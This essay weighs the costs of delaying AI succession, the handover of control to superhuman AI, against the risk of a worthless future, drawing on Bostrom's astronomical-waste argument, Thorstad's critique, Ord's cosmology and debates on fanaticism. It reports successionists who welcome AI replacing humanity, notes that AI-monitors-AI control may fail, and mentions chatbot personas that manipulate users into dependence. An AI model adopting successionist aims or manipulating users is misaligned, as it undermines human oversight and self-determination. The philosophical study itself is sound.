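# The Costs of Delaying AI Successors Weighed Against the Risk of a Worthless Future

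## What AI succession is, and what is at stake in waiting

AI succession is the transfer of control over the future from humanity to artificial minds. People who think it is possible have three options: launch superhuman AI soon and let it take over, wait until they better understand what they would be creating, or never do it. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree about how much people lose by waiting and how bad the wrong successor could be.

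The successor that takes over may be a single artificial mind or a civilization of billions of them. The definition of AI succession leaves open whether any humans survive. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay on opinion among AI developers in San Francisco, uses "handover" where humanity lives on in comfort while AI sets its direction, and "successionism" where people accept or welcome the replacement of the species. AI succession in the broad sense covers both, since humans lose control in both.

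Minds copied from human brains into computers are a borderline case of AI succession. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term obscures a large group of people who reject rule by alien machines but hope that digital versions of themselves will displace the biological species. Whether that would be succession depends on whether such a copy is still one of us, which nobody has settled.

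Launching a superhuman AI and handing control to it seem to be separate decisions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people could launch such systems and stay in charge by using AI to monitor and restrain other AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Barak's proposal and doubts that such arrangements would hold. He thinks not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as dangerous as one. If he is right, launching a superhuman AI would eventually lead to handing it control. Many people in the industry seem to expect this without liking it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people share it because they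 think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Delay can therefore mean postponing the launch or the handover, and it can range from a developer pausing for a few weeks to a worldwide ban on superhuman AI.

### Who welcomes succession, and who opposes it

The idea that machines might be humanity's proper heirs is older than today's AI systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many because he regarded future machines as "our progeny, 'mind children' built in our image and likeness". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial and reward), has also compared AI to children. Parents guide their children and then let them become their own beings, and he expects AI to be no different. In *The future of AI*, a February talk at a mathematics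 institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) went further and presented AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should therefore embrace. This inference is weak, because old age is also inevitable and few people conclude that they should hasten it.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Musk has since written more warmly of the prospect. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post of 5 October 2026 in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and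 then gives way to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though he did not say in the post what would happen to them.

Sigal Samuel's Vox article, written at the end of May 2026, argues for a new humanism in opposition to the successionists. It opens at "Worthy Successor", an invitation-only symposium held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organizer, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants humanity to build a successor that can carry consciousness forward better than humans can. One guest, a biologist, wanted people to merge with AI and then let AI direct its own evolution and ours, though he did not expect every human to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said he could accept human extinction, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.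 One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

It is hard to say how common such opinions are. Samuel insists that they are no longer fringe and points to guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Teslo moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and heard people there say they would accept humanity disappearing if something better replaced it, but still thinks few people hold the view. Both are judging from the people they met. The presence of invited guests from large laboratories shows that some people there hold the view, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

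The most systematic critique is Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which mostly concerns why the idea spreads. Kulveit is an AI safety researcher. People who build AI usually know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control, yet they keep building. They also want to think well of themselves and dread becoming obsolete. Kulveit expects a culture to find stories that relieve this tension. Succession does so by making the builder a hero with history on their side and promising a good future. Kulveit traces the story to ideas already in circulation, including contempt for humans as violent apes, the campaign against speciesism, and the picture of AI systems as our children.

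Explaining why people find a belief comforting cannot show that it is false, and Kulveit says openly that the main text sets aside whether successionism is true. A successionist could also reply that attachment to one's own species is comforting. Kulveit argues against successionism on the merits in an appendix. There, Kulveit accuses successionists of conflating the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable with the stronger claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Kulveit also warns against mistaking skill at persuasion for moral insight, since some chatbot personas already talk their users into emotional dependence and into campaigning for AI rights. Finally, Kulveit argues that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so anyone who intends to replace humanity would probably have to use force or trickery.

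Kulveit does not rule out succession forever. Humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and might then choose some kind of handover after long thought. The essay therefore supports waiting more strongly than it supports never handing over.

### Worthless futures, and the risks of launching and of waiting

One of Kulveit's objections is that replacing humanity could destroy, perhaps permanently, things people do not yet understand. The extreme case is a worthless future, in which the successor lasts and spreads but produces little or nothing of value, much as bindweed can thrive in a garden while crowding out everything the gardener was growing.

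A future can be worthless because nothing in it is conscious. A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling warmth or boredom. Machines might build cities, prove theorems and settle other planets without feeling anything. Enthusiasts and critics of AI succession largely agree that such a future would be worthless. Faggella describes consciousness as a flame that humanity carries and that AI might carry further, so on his own terms a successor without consciousness would have failed to carry it on.

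A future can also be worthless because the successor's aims have no worth. The stock example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. A more homely one is the heir to a fortune who spends his money and his years filling warehouses with bottle caps. Here consciousness may be present and the outcome still empty, though how empty depends on one's theory of value. Someone who thinks that only felt happiness matters will credit the bottle-cap collector with a good life if he enjoys it, and will say the same of a galaxy of contented paperclip makers. Someone who thinks that a good life also takes love, knowledge or beauty will find very little there. (A future full of suffering minds would be worse than worthless.)

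Three kinds of risk enter the decision whether to wait. Failure risk is the probability that a launch now would end in human extinction or in a worthless future. This risk may depend on timing, just as a new bridge may be much more likely to collapse if the town opens it today than if the town inspects it for another month first. The safety case for waiting depends entirely on failure risk falling in this way. Whether it does, and how fast, is a factual question on which people in the debate disagree.

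Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what life from Earth could achieve. Humanity could survive a catastrophe and still permanently lose nearly everything it might have become. A handover to a successor with worthless aims would be one such catastrophe, even if that successor kept people fed and housed. Those who study existential risk put it in a class apart from other risks because of how much future there may be to lose. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and that "trillions of years lie ahead of us".

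Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than the launch of superhuman AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Because of this risk, waiting is not automatically the safe option. A family that stays in its old house until an electrician has checked the new one avoids the risk of a fire in the new house, but could still have a fire in the old one. If the old house is dangerous enough, the family should move before the check is complete.

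### Whether lives that never begin count as a loss

How bad a worthless future or a long delay would be depends on whether creating a good life makes the world better. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child. They are confident that the child would have a good life, and they expect to be equally content either way. On the total view, all good lives count equally, including those of people who need never exist, so the world is better with the child in it. On the person-affecting view, only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway counts. If the couple remain childless, no one misses out, because there is no child to be deprived of a life. On this view, neither choice makes the world better, and the couple may do as they like.

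Each view has an awkward consequence. Suppose the same couple's doctor tells them that any child they have would live a short life in constant pain. Nearly everyone would call this a strong reason not to conceive. A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why, since this child's existence also depends on the couple's choice. The total view explains why, but it also implies that the couple would improve the world by having a tenth child whose life was barely worth living, as long as the rest of the family lost less than the child gained. Philosophers have amended both views to avoid these results but have not agreed on a version that succeeds.

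The minds of a future AI civilization, like a child not yet conceived, do not exist yet. On the total view, their existence would be an enormous good if they were conscious and led good lives, and extinction or a worthless future would mean losing all of it. On the person-affecting view, their happiness gives nobody a reason to create them. Successionists who appeal to the happiness of future minds therefore rely on something close to the total view, even if they don't say so.

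Someone with a person-affecting view can still fear a reckless launch, which might kill everyone now alive, and object to a long wait, during which people now alive will die of diseases that AI might have cured. But the view gives no weight to people not yet born, which removes the main reason for treating extinction as vastly worse than the deaths of those it kills.

### Four costs of waiting

People die every day of illness and old age. If superhuman AI would bring cures, each day of effective delay, starting with the first, means more people die before the cures arrive. These deaths matter on both the total view and the person-affecting view. How many there would be depends on whether the cures require superhuman AI, or whether doctors could get many of them from the more limited systems they would keep using during the delay.

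**Forgone benefits.** Besides saving lives, AI might bring wealth, leisure, knowledge and relief from chronic illness, and people go without these while they wait. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) attributes a strong form of this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. They are said to hold that once AI demonstrably cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Proponents draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which they say people ought to prefer once statistics show them to be safer than human drivers. Mills relies largely on unnamed sources for what people inside the company believe. Amodei rejected the account the same day, writing that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination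 (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His denial is on the record, but it doesn't establish what his employees think.

In his full reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei separates AI that governs from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug, and he expects the second kind to save many lives. If the two can be kept separate, people who postpone only the handover give up far less than people who postpone the technology. But if Mowshowitz is right that humans lose control once superintelligent systems exist, they cannot have the full benefits without the handover, and keeping control means giving up more.

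**Cosmic resources.** Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of any ship. Astronomical waste means the good lives that never come about because this energy goes unused while people delay settling space. Artificial minds matter here because, as The American Scholar points out, bodies that need oxygen, water and food cannot get to other galaxies. This waste may outweigh all other losses from delay on the total view, but it hardly counts on the person-affecting view, since almost all of the lives in question belong to people who need never exist.

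**The power to enforce a wait.** A single company can pause on its own, but a worldwide wait requires somebody who can detect and stop anyone who goes ahead, in any country, for as long as the wait lasts. An authority with that reach could use it for other ends or refuse to give it up. Sutton sees the danger there. He holds that in the politics of AI, as in the politics of people, we should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation. Kulveit's remark about force and trickery is a reminder that an unregulated race may also concentrate power in the hands of the successor or its makers.

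## Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety outweighs speed

On the total view, the largest loss from delay may be the starlight that goes unused while people wait. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated in 2003 how many lives that energy could have supported. The number is enormous, but he concluded that people who want to create as many good lives as possible should still put safety before speed. He was concerned with any delay in developing the technology that would let civilization spread to other stars. He barely mentioned superhuman AI, but his reasoning applies to the launch of any technology that might either open up space or end humanity's chance of settling it.

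### How many lives each second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization could build a planet-sized computer powered by a star, and Bostrom cites an estimate that it would perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so one star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and all the stars together could power 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ lives that never begin. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

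Many people doubt that a simulated mind could live a life, so Bostrom also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives. This is a thousand trillion times lower than the estimate for simulated minds, but he thinks the exact figure is unimportant as long as it is huge. He sets aside a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century of delay, because it assumes that a civilization could use all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to that.

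This could be read as a case for haste. If an inventor's work let settlement begin one second earlier, it would add more than ten trillion lives, even on the biological estimate. That is about a hundred times as many people as have ever lived, and more than any doctor or aid worker could save.

### Why the risk of failure outweighs the delay

The second the inventor saves is worth something only if settlement happens. Suppose a farmer has land where an orchard could bear fruit for a hundred years. If he plants this spring, there is a 10% chance that blight will kill every tree. If he spends a year treating the soil first, the chance falls to 5%, but he loses a harvest. Planting now gives him 90 harvests on average, and waiting gives him 94. If he had the land for only ten years, he should plant now, because he would average 9 harvests instead of 8.6.

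Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can cause or prevent last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but assuming a future of a billion years gives roughly this figure, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. The acceptable delay is longer when success is well short of certain. If the chance of success is only 50 per cent, an extra percentage point would justify waiting nearly 20 million years.

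The number of future lives doesn't affect this comparison. Whether a settled supercluster holds 10²³ people or 10³⁸ simulated minds, a year of delay loses one year's worth of them, and a percentage point of risk loses one per cent of them all. Only the length of the future matters. The share of the value at stake that is lost in each year of waiting, *k*, is about one in a billion on Bostrom's assumptions. Another year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of failure by more than about one in a billion. So he tells utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare, to "Minimize existential risk!" and to treat speed as an afterthought.

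Bostrom's title refers to the value lost by settling space late, but other writers often use it to mean the value lost if humanity goes extinct or settles space badly, which he thought more important. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out this usage and suggests calling the larger loss "astronomical stakes".

Bostrom sometimes describes his goal as raising the probability that colonization will eventually occur, but a worthless AI successor could colonize the supercluster more thoroughly than people would. He also assumes that lives in a settled supercluster would be worth living, because any civilization able to settle it could probably make its members' lives at least tolerable. This assumption is reasonable for our own descendants but not for every successor. His definition of existential risk covers a worthless future, so "minimize existential risk" is a better statement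 of his conclusion.

### Discounting, adding up lives, and dangers during the wait

Bostrom's figure depends on counting future welfare as much as present welfare. Suppose a government instead counts each year's benefits as worth 1% less than those of the year before. Postponing the whole future by a year then reduces its value by about 1%, however long the future lasts. This loss is ten million times larger than Bostrom's, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only a year or two.

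Bostrom writes that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but this is true only of very low rates or rates that fall towards zero over time. Economists commonly discount climate damage by several per cent a year. Many philosophers reply that a broken leg hurts just as much in 2300 as it does today. If they are right, the only good reason to discount distant welfare is that it may never exist.

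He also assumes that value adds up across lives, so that the trillionth happy life counts as much as the first. Someone who cares about variety might think another trillion similar lives add very little. Bostrom answers that his argument needs only some significant part of the good to add up. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives a less obvious reply, which covers some views on which value does not simply add up. One such view judges a world by its average welfare. If the world already contains a vast number of lives that our choices cannot affect, such as past people and animals, then adding happy lives raises the average roughly in proportion to how many we add, just as each additional strong pupil at a huge school raises its average mark by about the same small amount. The size of the future can therefore matter enormously even on an average view, provided the unaffected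 population is enormous too.

The argument also holds only if delay lowers risk. If safety researchers make no progress during a pause, or less careful developers use the time to catch up, people wait longer for the benefits without reducing the risk.

Meanwhile, a civilization that waits could perish from something else. If that background risk is one in ten thousand a year, each year of waiting reduces the expected future by one ten-thousandth, which is 100,000 times the loss from unused starlight. Lowering failure risk by one percentage point then justifies a wait of only about a century, and a civilization that tried to wait ten million years would almost certainly not survive. Under a model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in a later paper, people should keep waiting as long as safety improves each year by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. The 10 million years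 is thus the delay that one percentage point of safety would justify in a world with no background risk, and Bostrom did not propose it as a plan.

### If the danger does not end with the launch

Bostrom's billion-year future also depends on civilization staying safe after it survives the present dangers. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most thorough case against assuming this. His paper *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *c*, and humanity faces the same chance of extinction, *h*, in each one. The expected value of the future is then *c*(1 − *h*)/*h*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

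If people could remove this century's risk completely, they would gain exactly one century's worth of value, whether the risk had been 20% or 2%, because they would face the same danger again in the next century. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is therefore worth five years of human life at today's scale, while Bostrom's calculation gave ten million years.

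The same holds for delay. If a world faces a 20% risk of existential catastrophe every century, it loses about 0.2% of its expected future with each year of waiting. Cutting the risk of a failed launch by one percentage point therefore makes up for a wait of about five years, or perhaps ten if the launch has a 50% chance of failing.

A defender of Bostrom might reply that later centuries will be far more valuable than ours because civilization will be spreading through space. A civilization expanding in every direction at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that if value grows just as fast, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present-day centuries when the risk stays at 20% per century, and 75 billion when it stays at 0.02%. Expansion therefore makes a vast difference mainly if the world is already safe. This is awkward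 for those who urge caution because they think the world is very dangerous, since the more dangerous they think it will remain, the less this century's safety is worth.

They can escape by holding that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under this hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon drop to a low level and stay there, if humanity survives that long. The table gives his values, in centuries of present-day human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

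| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Safety is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

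Humanity would need far lower existential risk than any in the table to last a billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows that humanity would need to reduce the risk to around one in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. It would need a risk of about one in ten million per century to last a billion years on average. Estimates for this century often run from 15% to 20%. Each generation would have to keep the risk low and could do little to make later generations do the same.

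Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds them all too weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how ordinary gains in patience or cooperation could cut risk a thousandfold. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues using an economic model. But the risk in his model comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology, and his result requires societies to spend wisely. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but less so from an engineered plague that can travel by spaceship or a hostile AI that has already taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but they will take millennia to build.

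Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason to expect the time of perils to end, the one that matters most for AI succession. A superhuman AI might end it by taking control of civilization and managing its risks. He mentions this possibility in a footnote but says it raises questions too difficult for one paper. If a good successor could make civilization permanently safe, a single launch would decide almost everything, and Bostrom's argument would regain most of its force. If rival AI systems went on fighting and building weapons, Thorstad's argument would be the stronger one. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why advanced aliens might be lying dormant, optimistically assumes that mature expanding civilizations have probably reduced their existential risks to a minimum. That seems plausible of any civilization that has survived long enough to count as mature, but it does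 not show how likely ours is to become one.

Thorstad also objects that writers on the far future confuse how many people a region could hold with how many it will hold. Most demographers expect the human population to peak this century and then shrink. One projection he cites puts all future births at 20 to 30 billion if fertility settles a little below the replacement rate. Thorstad notes that digital populations programmed to value expansion would be more likely than humans to fill the available space. His objection is therefore weaker against Bostrom's largest estimate, which counts simulated minds, than against his biological one, but only for people who accept that such minds can have lives worth living.

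### What a shorter future does to the comparison

If the future is short, the deaths of people alive today can matter as much as the risk of losing everything. Suppose that civilization lasts only 1,000 years after the launch, with a steady population of 10 billion. That future contains 10¹³ years of life, so one percentage point of failure risk is an expected loss of 10¹¹ life-years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, and supposes that medicine after a successful launch could give people a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If each person who dies during a one-year wait loses 1,400 years, the total loss is about 9 × 10¹⁰ life-years. By this report's own arithmetic, then, a year's delay that removes one percentage point of risk roughly breaks even.

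The example counts 1,400 lost years per death in a future that lasts only 1,000. Capping the loss at 1,000 years per death reduces the total to about 6 × 10¹⁰ life-years, which favours waiting somewhat more. A more important problem is that the two sides of the sum come from different ethical views. On a strict total view, the deaths may count for much less, because if the population stays at 10 billion, someone else is born to live the years that the dead would have lived. The example therefore suits someone who cares both about future generations and about the particular people who would die. For that person, the length of the future determines whether waiting is better. If the same civilization lasted a million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would outweigh more than a thousand years of deaths.

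Nobody knows how long the future will be, and the longest possibilities dominate any average. In an online discussion, Thorstad imagines someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis only a one in 100,000 chance of being true. That low probability cuts the value of work on the far future by a factor of 100,000, but in his example such work is still ten billion times better than the alternatives. A small chance of a safe, billion-year future can therefore restore Bostrom's conclusion.

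### Tiny chances of vast value

Many people feel that something has gone wrong when a one in 100,000 chance settles every decision. Philosophers call the view that permits this "fanaticism." *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the sure benefit if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would certainly save a person from malaria. The other does research that has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of letting blissful minds live forever in the far future. If the donor simply multiplies probabilities by values, she should fund the research and let the malaria patient die.

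Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on whether colonization happens, this outweighs their effect on when it happens. In a later paper he claimed that lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. Someone who accepts this could justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive, including a very long wait, for a barely measurable gain in safety. The objection is that no sensible ethical theory should require such sacrifices.

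The charge of fanaticism is weaker when waiting would make AI substantially safer. People who want to delay superhuman AI often believe that the risk of failure is 10% or more and that better research could lower it by whole percentage points. It would not be fanatical for an airline to ground its planes over a 1% chance of a crash. The size of the loss remains speculative, because the claim that one percentage point is worth millions of years of delay rests on a small chance of a very long, safe and populous future.

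Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that the common remedy of ignoring probabilities below some threshold helps less than it seems to, because existential risk rarely involves a choice between certainty and a long shot. Suppose the risk of failure is 30% and a month's delay would lower it to 29.999%. Success and failure are both quite likely either way, so neither probability is small enough to ignore, even though the delay barely changes them. A theory that ignores remote possibilities can still imply that people should give up a lot for that small reduction in risk, and so can a theory that sets an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

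Tarsney proves that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up at least one of three plausible principles. The first is that preferences should not run in circles, the second is a weak form of the rule that people should prefer an option that is better whatever happens, and the third is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He recommends a middle position that does not require everyone to be a fanatic. On this view, a person may have no preference between a modest sure good and a tiny shift in the odds of a vast one. Someone who holds it could still insist on a year's delay to remove five percentage points of risk, while declining to say whether removing a billionth of a point is worth the deaths that occur in a single day.

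Wilkinson is more willing to accept fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The argument uses a series of gambles that starts with saving one life for certain. Each later gamble has a slightly smaller chance of winning a vastly larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, yet enough steps lead to a minute chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who rejects the last gamble must refuse some step. *Summary*, a short guide to Wilkinson's paper, explains that there must then be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, beats even a minuscule prize at the higher one. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in probability could matter so much.

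He adds a stranger difficulty for theories that avoid fanaticism by letting each additional good life count for less as the total grows. On such a theory, the value of saving the future depends on how many good lives there have already been, including in ancient Egypt, so a government ought to consider archaeological evidence before deciding whether to delay AI. Other philosophers have attacked this argument, and Wilkinson defends it against two of them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

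These arguments concern the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism, and a reader may decide to accept those drawbacks. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* presents a trilemma. A theory must be reckless about long shots, or too timid to allow a tiny increase in danger for an enormous gain, or allow that A is better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Each option is hard to accept. Until philosophers find a better one, Bostrom's argument seems safest when the delay is modest and the reduction in risk is large enough to notice, and weakest when living people would have to give up a great deal for a tiny reduction in risk.

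### Why living people might still prefer speed

In the last part of the 2003 paper, Bostrom turns to the person-affecting view. He first supposes that no one now alive will survive long enough to enjoy the resources of space. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of those it killed. Bostrom assumes an average loss of 40 years for each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That is a terrible loss, but he puts it in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction is one important cause among several, and people deciding where to help should consider where they can do the most good.

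He then questions whether everyone now alive will miss out. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing within a few decades. Forecasts of technology have often been wrong, so he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs below about 1%. How much those people would gain depends on whether great wealth keeps making life better. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem much happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that extra resources soon stop helping. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why more of those should stop making life better. Even a small chance of billions of years of excellent life could then be worth an enormous amount to each person now alive. The objection from fanaticism applies here as well, since the conclusion depends mostly on a 1%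 chance of a vast reward.

If that is right, people now alive could lose their chance of such a life either in an existential catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who holds the total view can accept the second kind of loss, because later people will enjoy the future instead. On the person-affecting view, benefits to people born later don't make up for that loss. Bostrom concludes that someone who holds this view should put more weight on rapid technological progress and balance the danger of dying of old age against the danger of dying in a catastrophe.

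Bostrom did not work out in 2003 where that balance lies. His 2026 paper does so from the standpoint of people who already exist, and leaves timing on the total view for later work.

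## How much of the universe each year of delay puts out of reach

On Bostrom's assumptions, each year of delay loses about a billionth of what humanity might achieve, a share based on a round guess at how long the future will last. A better estimate starts from how quickly the universe is moving out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated this rate in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) and got about one part in five billion a year, a fifth of Bostrom's figure.

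### Why galaxies slip out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. On the standard model of cosmology, these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years or so. A man walking to a town along a stretching road will never get there if the road ahead always grows faster than he walks. Similarly, because nothing travels faster than light, some galaxies are already so far away that a signal sent from Earth today would never reach them.

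Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we could still influence. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. We can see many galaxies that we could never reach, because the light we see left them when they were much closer.

The edge of this sphere moves inwards by about one light year every year. On average, three galaxies a year pass out of reach, or thousands of stars every second. The sphere is so large that losing 1% of it would take 50 million years. A billion-year delay would put about 20% out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, people could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together however much space expands. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* argues that a civilization probably couldn't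 slow the expansion, since the effects of anything it did would spread no faster than light.

Real ships would be slower than light. One averaging 10% of light speed could cover a tenth of the distance, and so reach only a thousandth of the galaxies. But the share lost to each year of delay is nearly the same at any speed above about 2% of light speed, so the estimate does not depend on guesses about future engineering.

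Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. Waiting may improve the prospects of all the galaxies still within reach. A year's delay would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in five billion, or if it made civilization better by the same proportion in every galaxy it settled.

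The galaxies that move out of reach first are also too far away for settlers there to keep in touch with home. A ship travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, but it could send a message home from only about 2 billion of them, those within half its maximum range. Slower settlers would hold a smaller territory, and at 26% of the speed of light they could never signal home from half of it, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). People who sent out the wrong successor could not correct it in these cut-off regions, which is a reason to get the successor right before it leaves.

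How much each year of delay puts out of reach depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion. The standard model treats its density as constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, people could eventually reach any galaxy, however long they waited. If it strengthened, it could tear apart galaxies and even atoms at some future date, and each year of waiting would use up a larger share of the time left. Ord thought the evidence in 2021 favoured the standard model but could not exclude the others.

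### Burning stars and rival civilizations

Delay also loses the energy that stars radiate in the meantime. Ord gives no yearly figure for this loss, but he offers reasons to think it is small. New stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years, and the smallest ones burn for trillions. Starlight will also carry off less than 0.1% of the stars' mass, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. If a civilization could use black holes this way, it could get more than fifty times as much energy from the stars' matter as they will ever give off as starlight.

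Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set a rough limit on the total yearly loss in a 2013 post that shares the title of Bostrom's paper. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so he thought it very unlikely that natural processes destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its accessible value each year, just as a lake that has lasted 10,000 years is probably not losing a tenth of its water every year. The argument is loose, and Ord's figure for expansion alone is twice Christiano's limit, but the two are close enough for this comparison. On Christiano's figure, a decade's wait would lose a billionth of the total, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe is an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

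Other civilizations may be a bigger worry, since Ord's 20 billion galaxies are available to us only if nobody else settles them first. The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues suggested in 2021 that the universe may be filling up with "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand quickly and transform the regions they settle. They infer this from how early humanity appeared. Many stars will burn for trillions of years, so one might expect most civilizations to arise much later than ours. If grabby aliens will soon occupy all the suitable planets, new civilizations can arise only while there is still room, which would explain why we appeared so early.

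Nobody has seen such a civilization, but Ord explains that one expanding towards us at half the speed of light would be halfway here before we could see it, and one moving at nearly the speed of light would give almost no warning. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting would imply a limit on our own expansion. Faster ships would help us only up to a point, because a civilization with the same technology and a head start would gain more from them.

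A simple calculation suggests how much territory we could lose by starting late. Suppose we would meet equally fast neighbours on every side a billion years after setting out. If we left a year later, each border would be closer to us by at least half the distance ships cover in a year. We would lose about two parts in a billion of our territory, ten times the loss from cosmic expansion. If we would meet them after only 100 million years, a year's delay would lose us ten times as much, or about two parts in 100 million.

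But a galaxy that someone else has settled may not be wasted. On the total view, a happy alien counts as much as a happy descendant of ours, so we lose only the difference between what the aliens do with the galaxy and what we would have done. If our own successor were going to be worthless, it would be better if the aliens got there first.

### When an earlier start has lasting value

Suppose a couple plan to build a house on a cliff that will fall into the sea in 2100. If they build a year late, they lose a year of living there. But if the cliff is sound and the timbers will rot 70 years after the house is built, they get 70 years in the house even if they build a year late.

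Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes this distinction for civilization as a whole. It plots the value humanity produces each year as a curve, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward by a year slides the curve to the left, and humanity skips a year at today's level of value. If the end date does not move, humanity gains a year at the final level, which could be vastly higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, it gains nothing. A delay has the opposite effect in each case.

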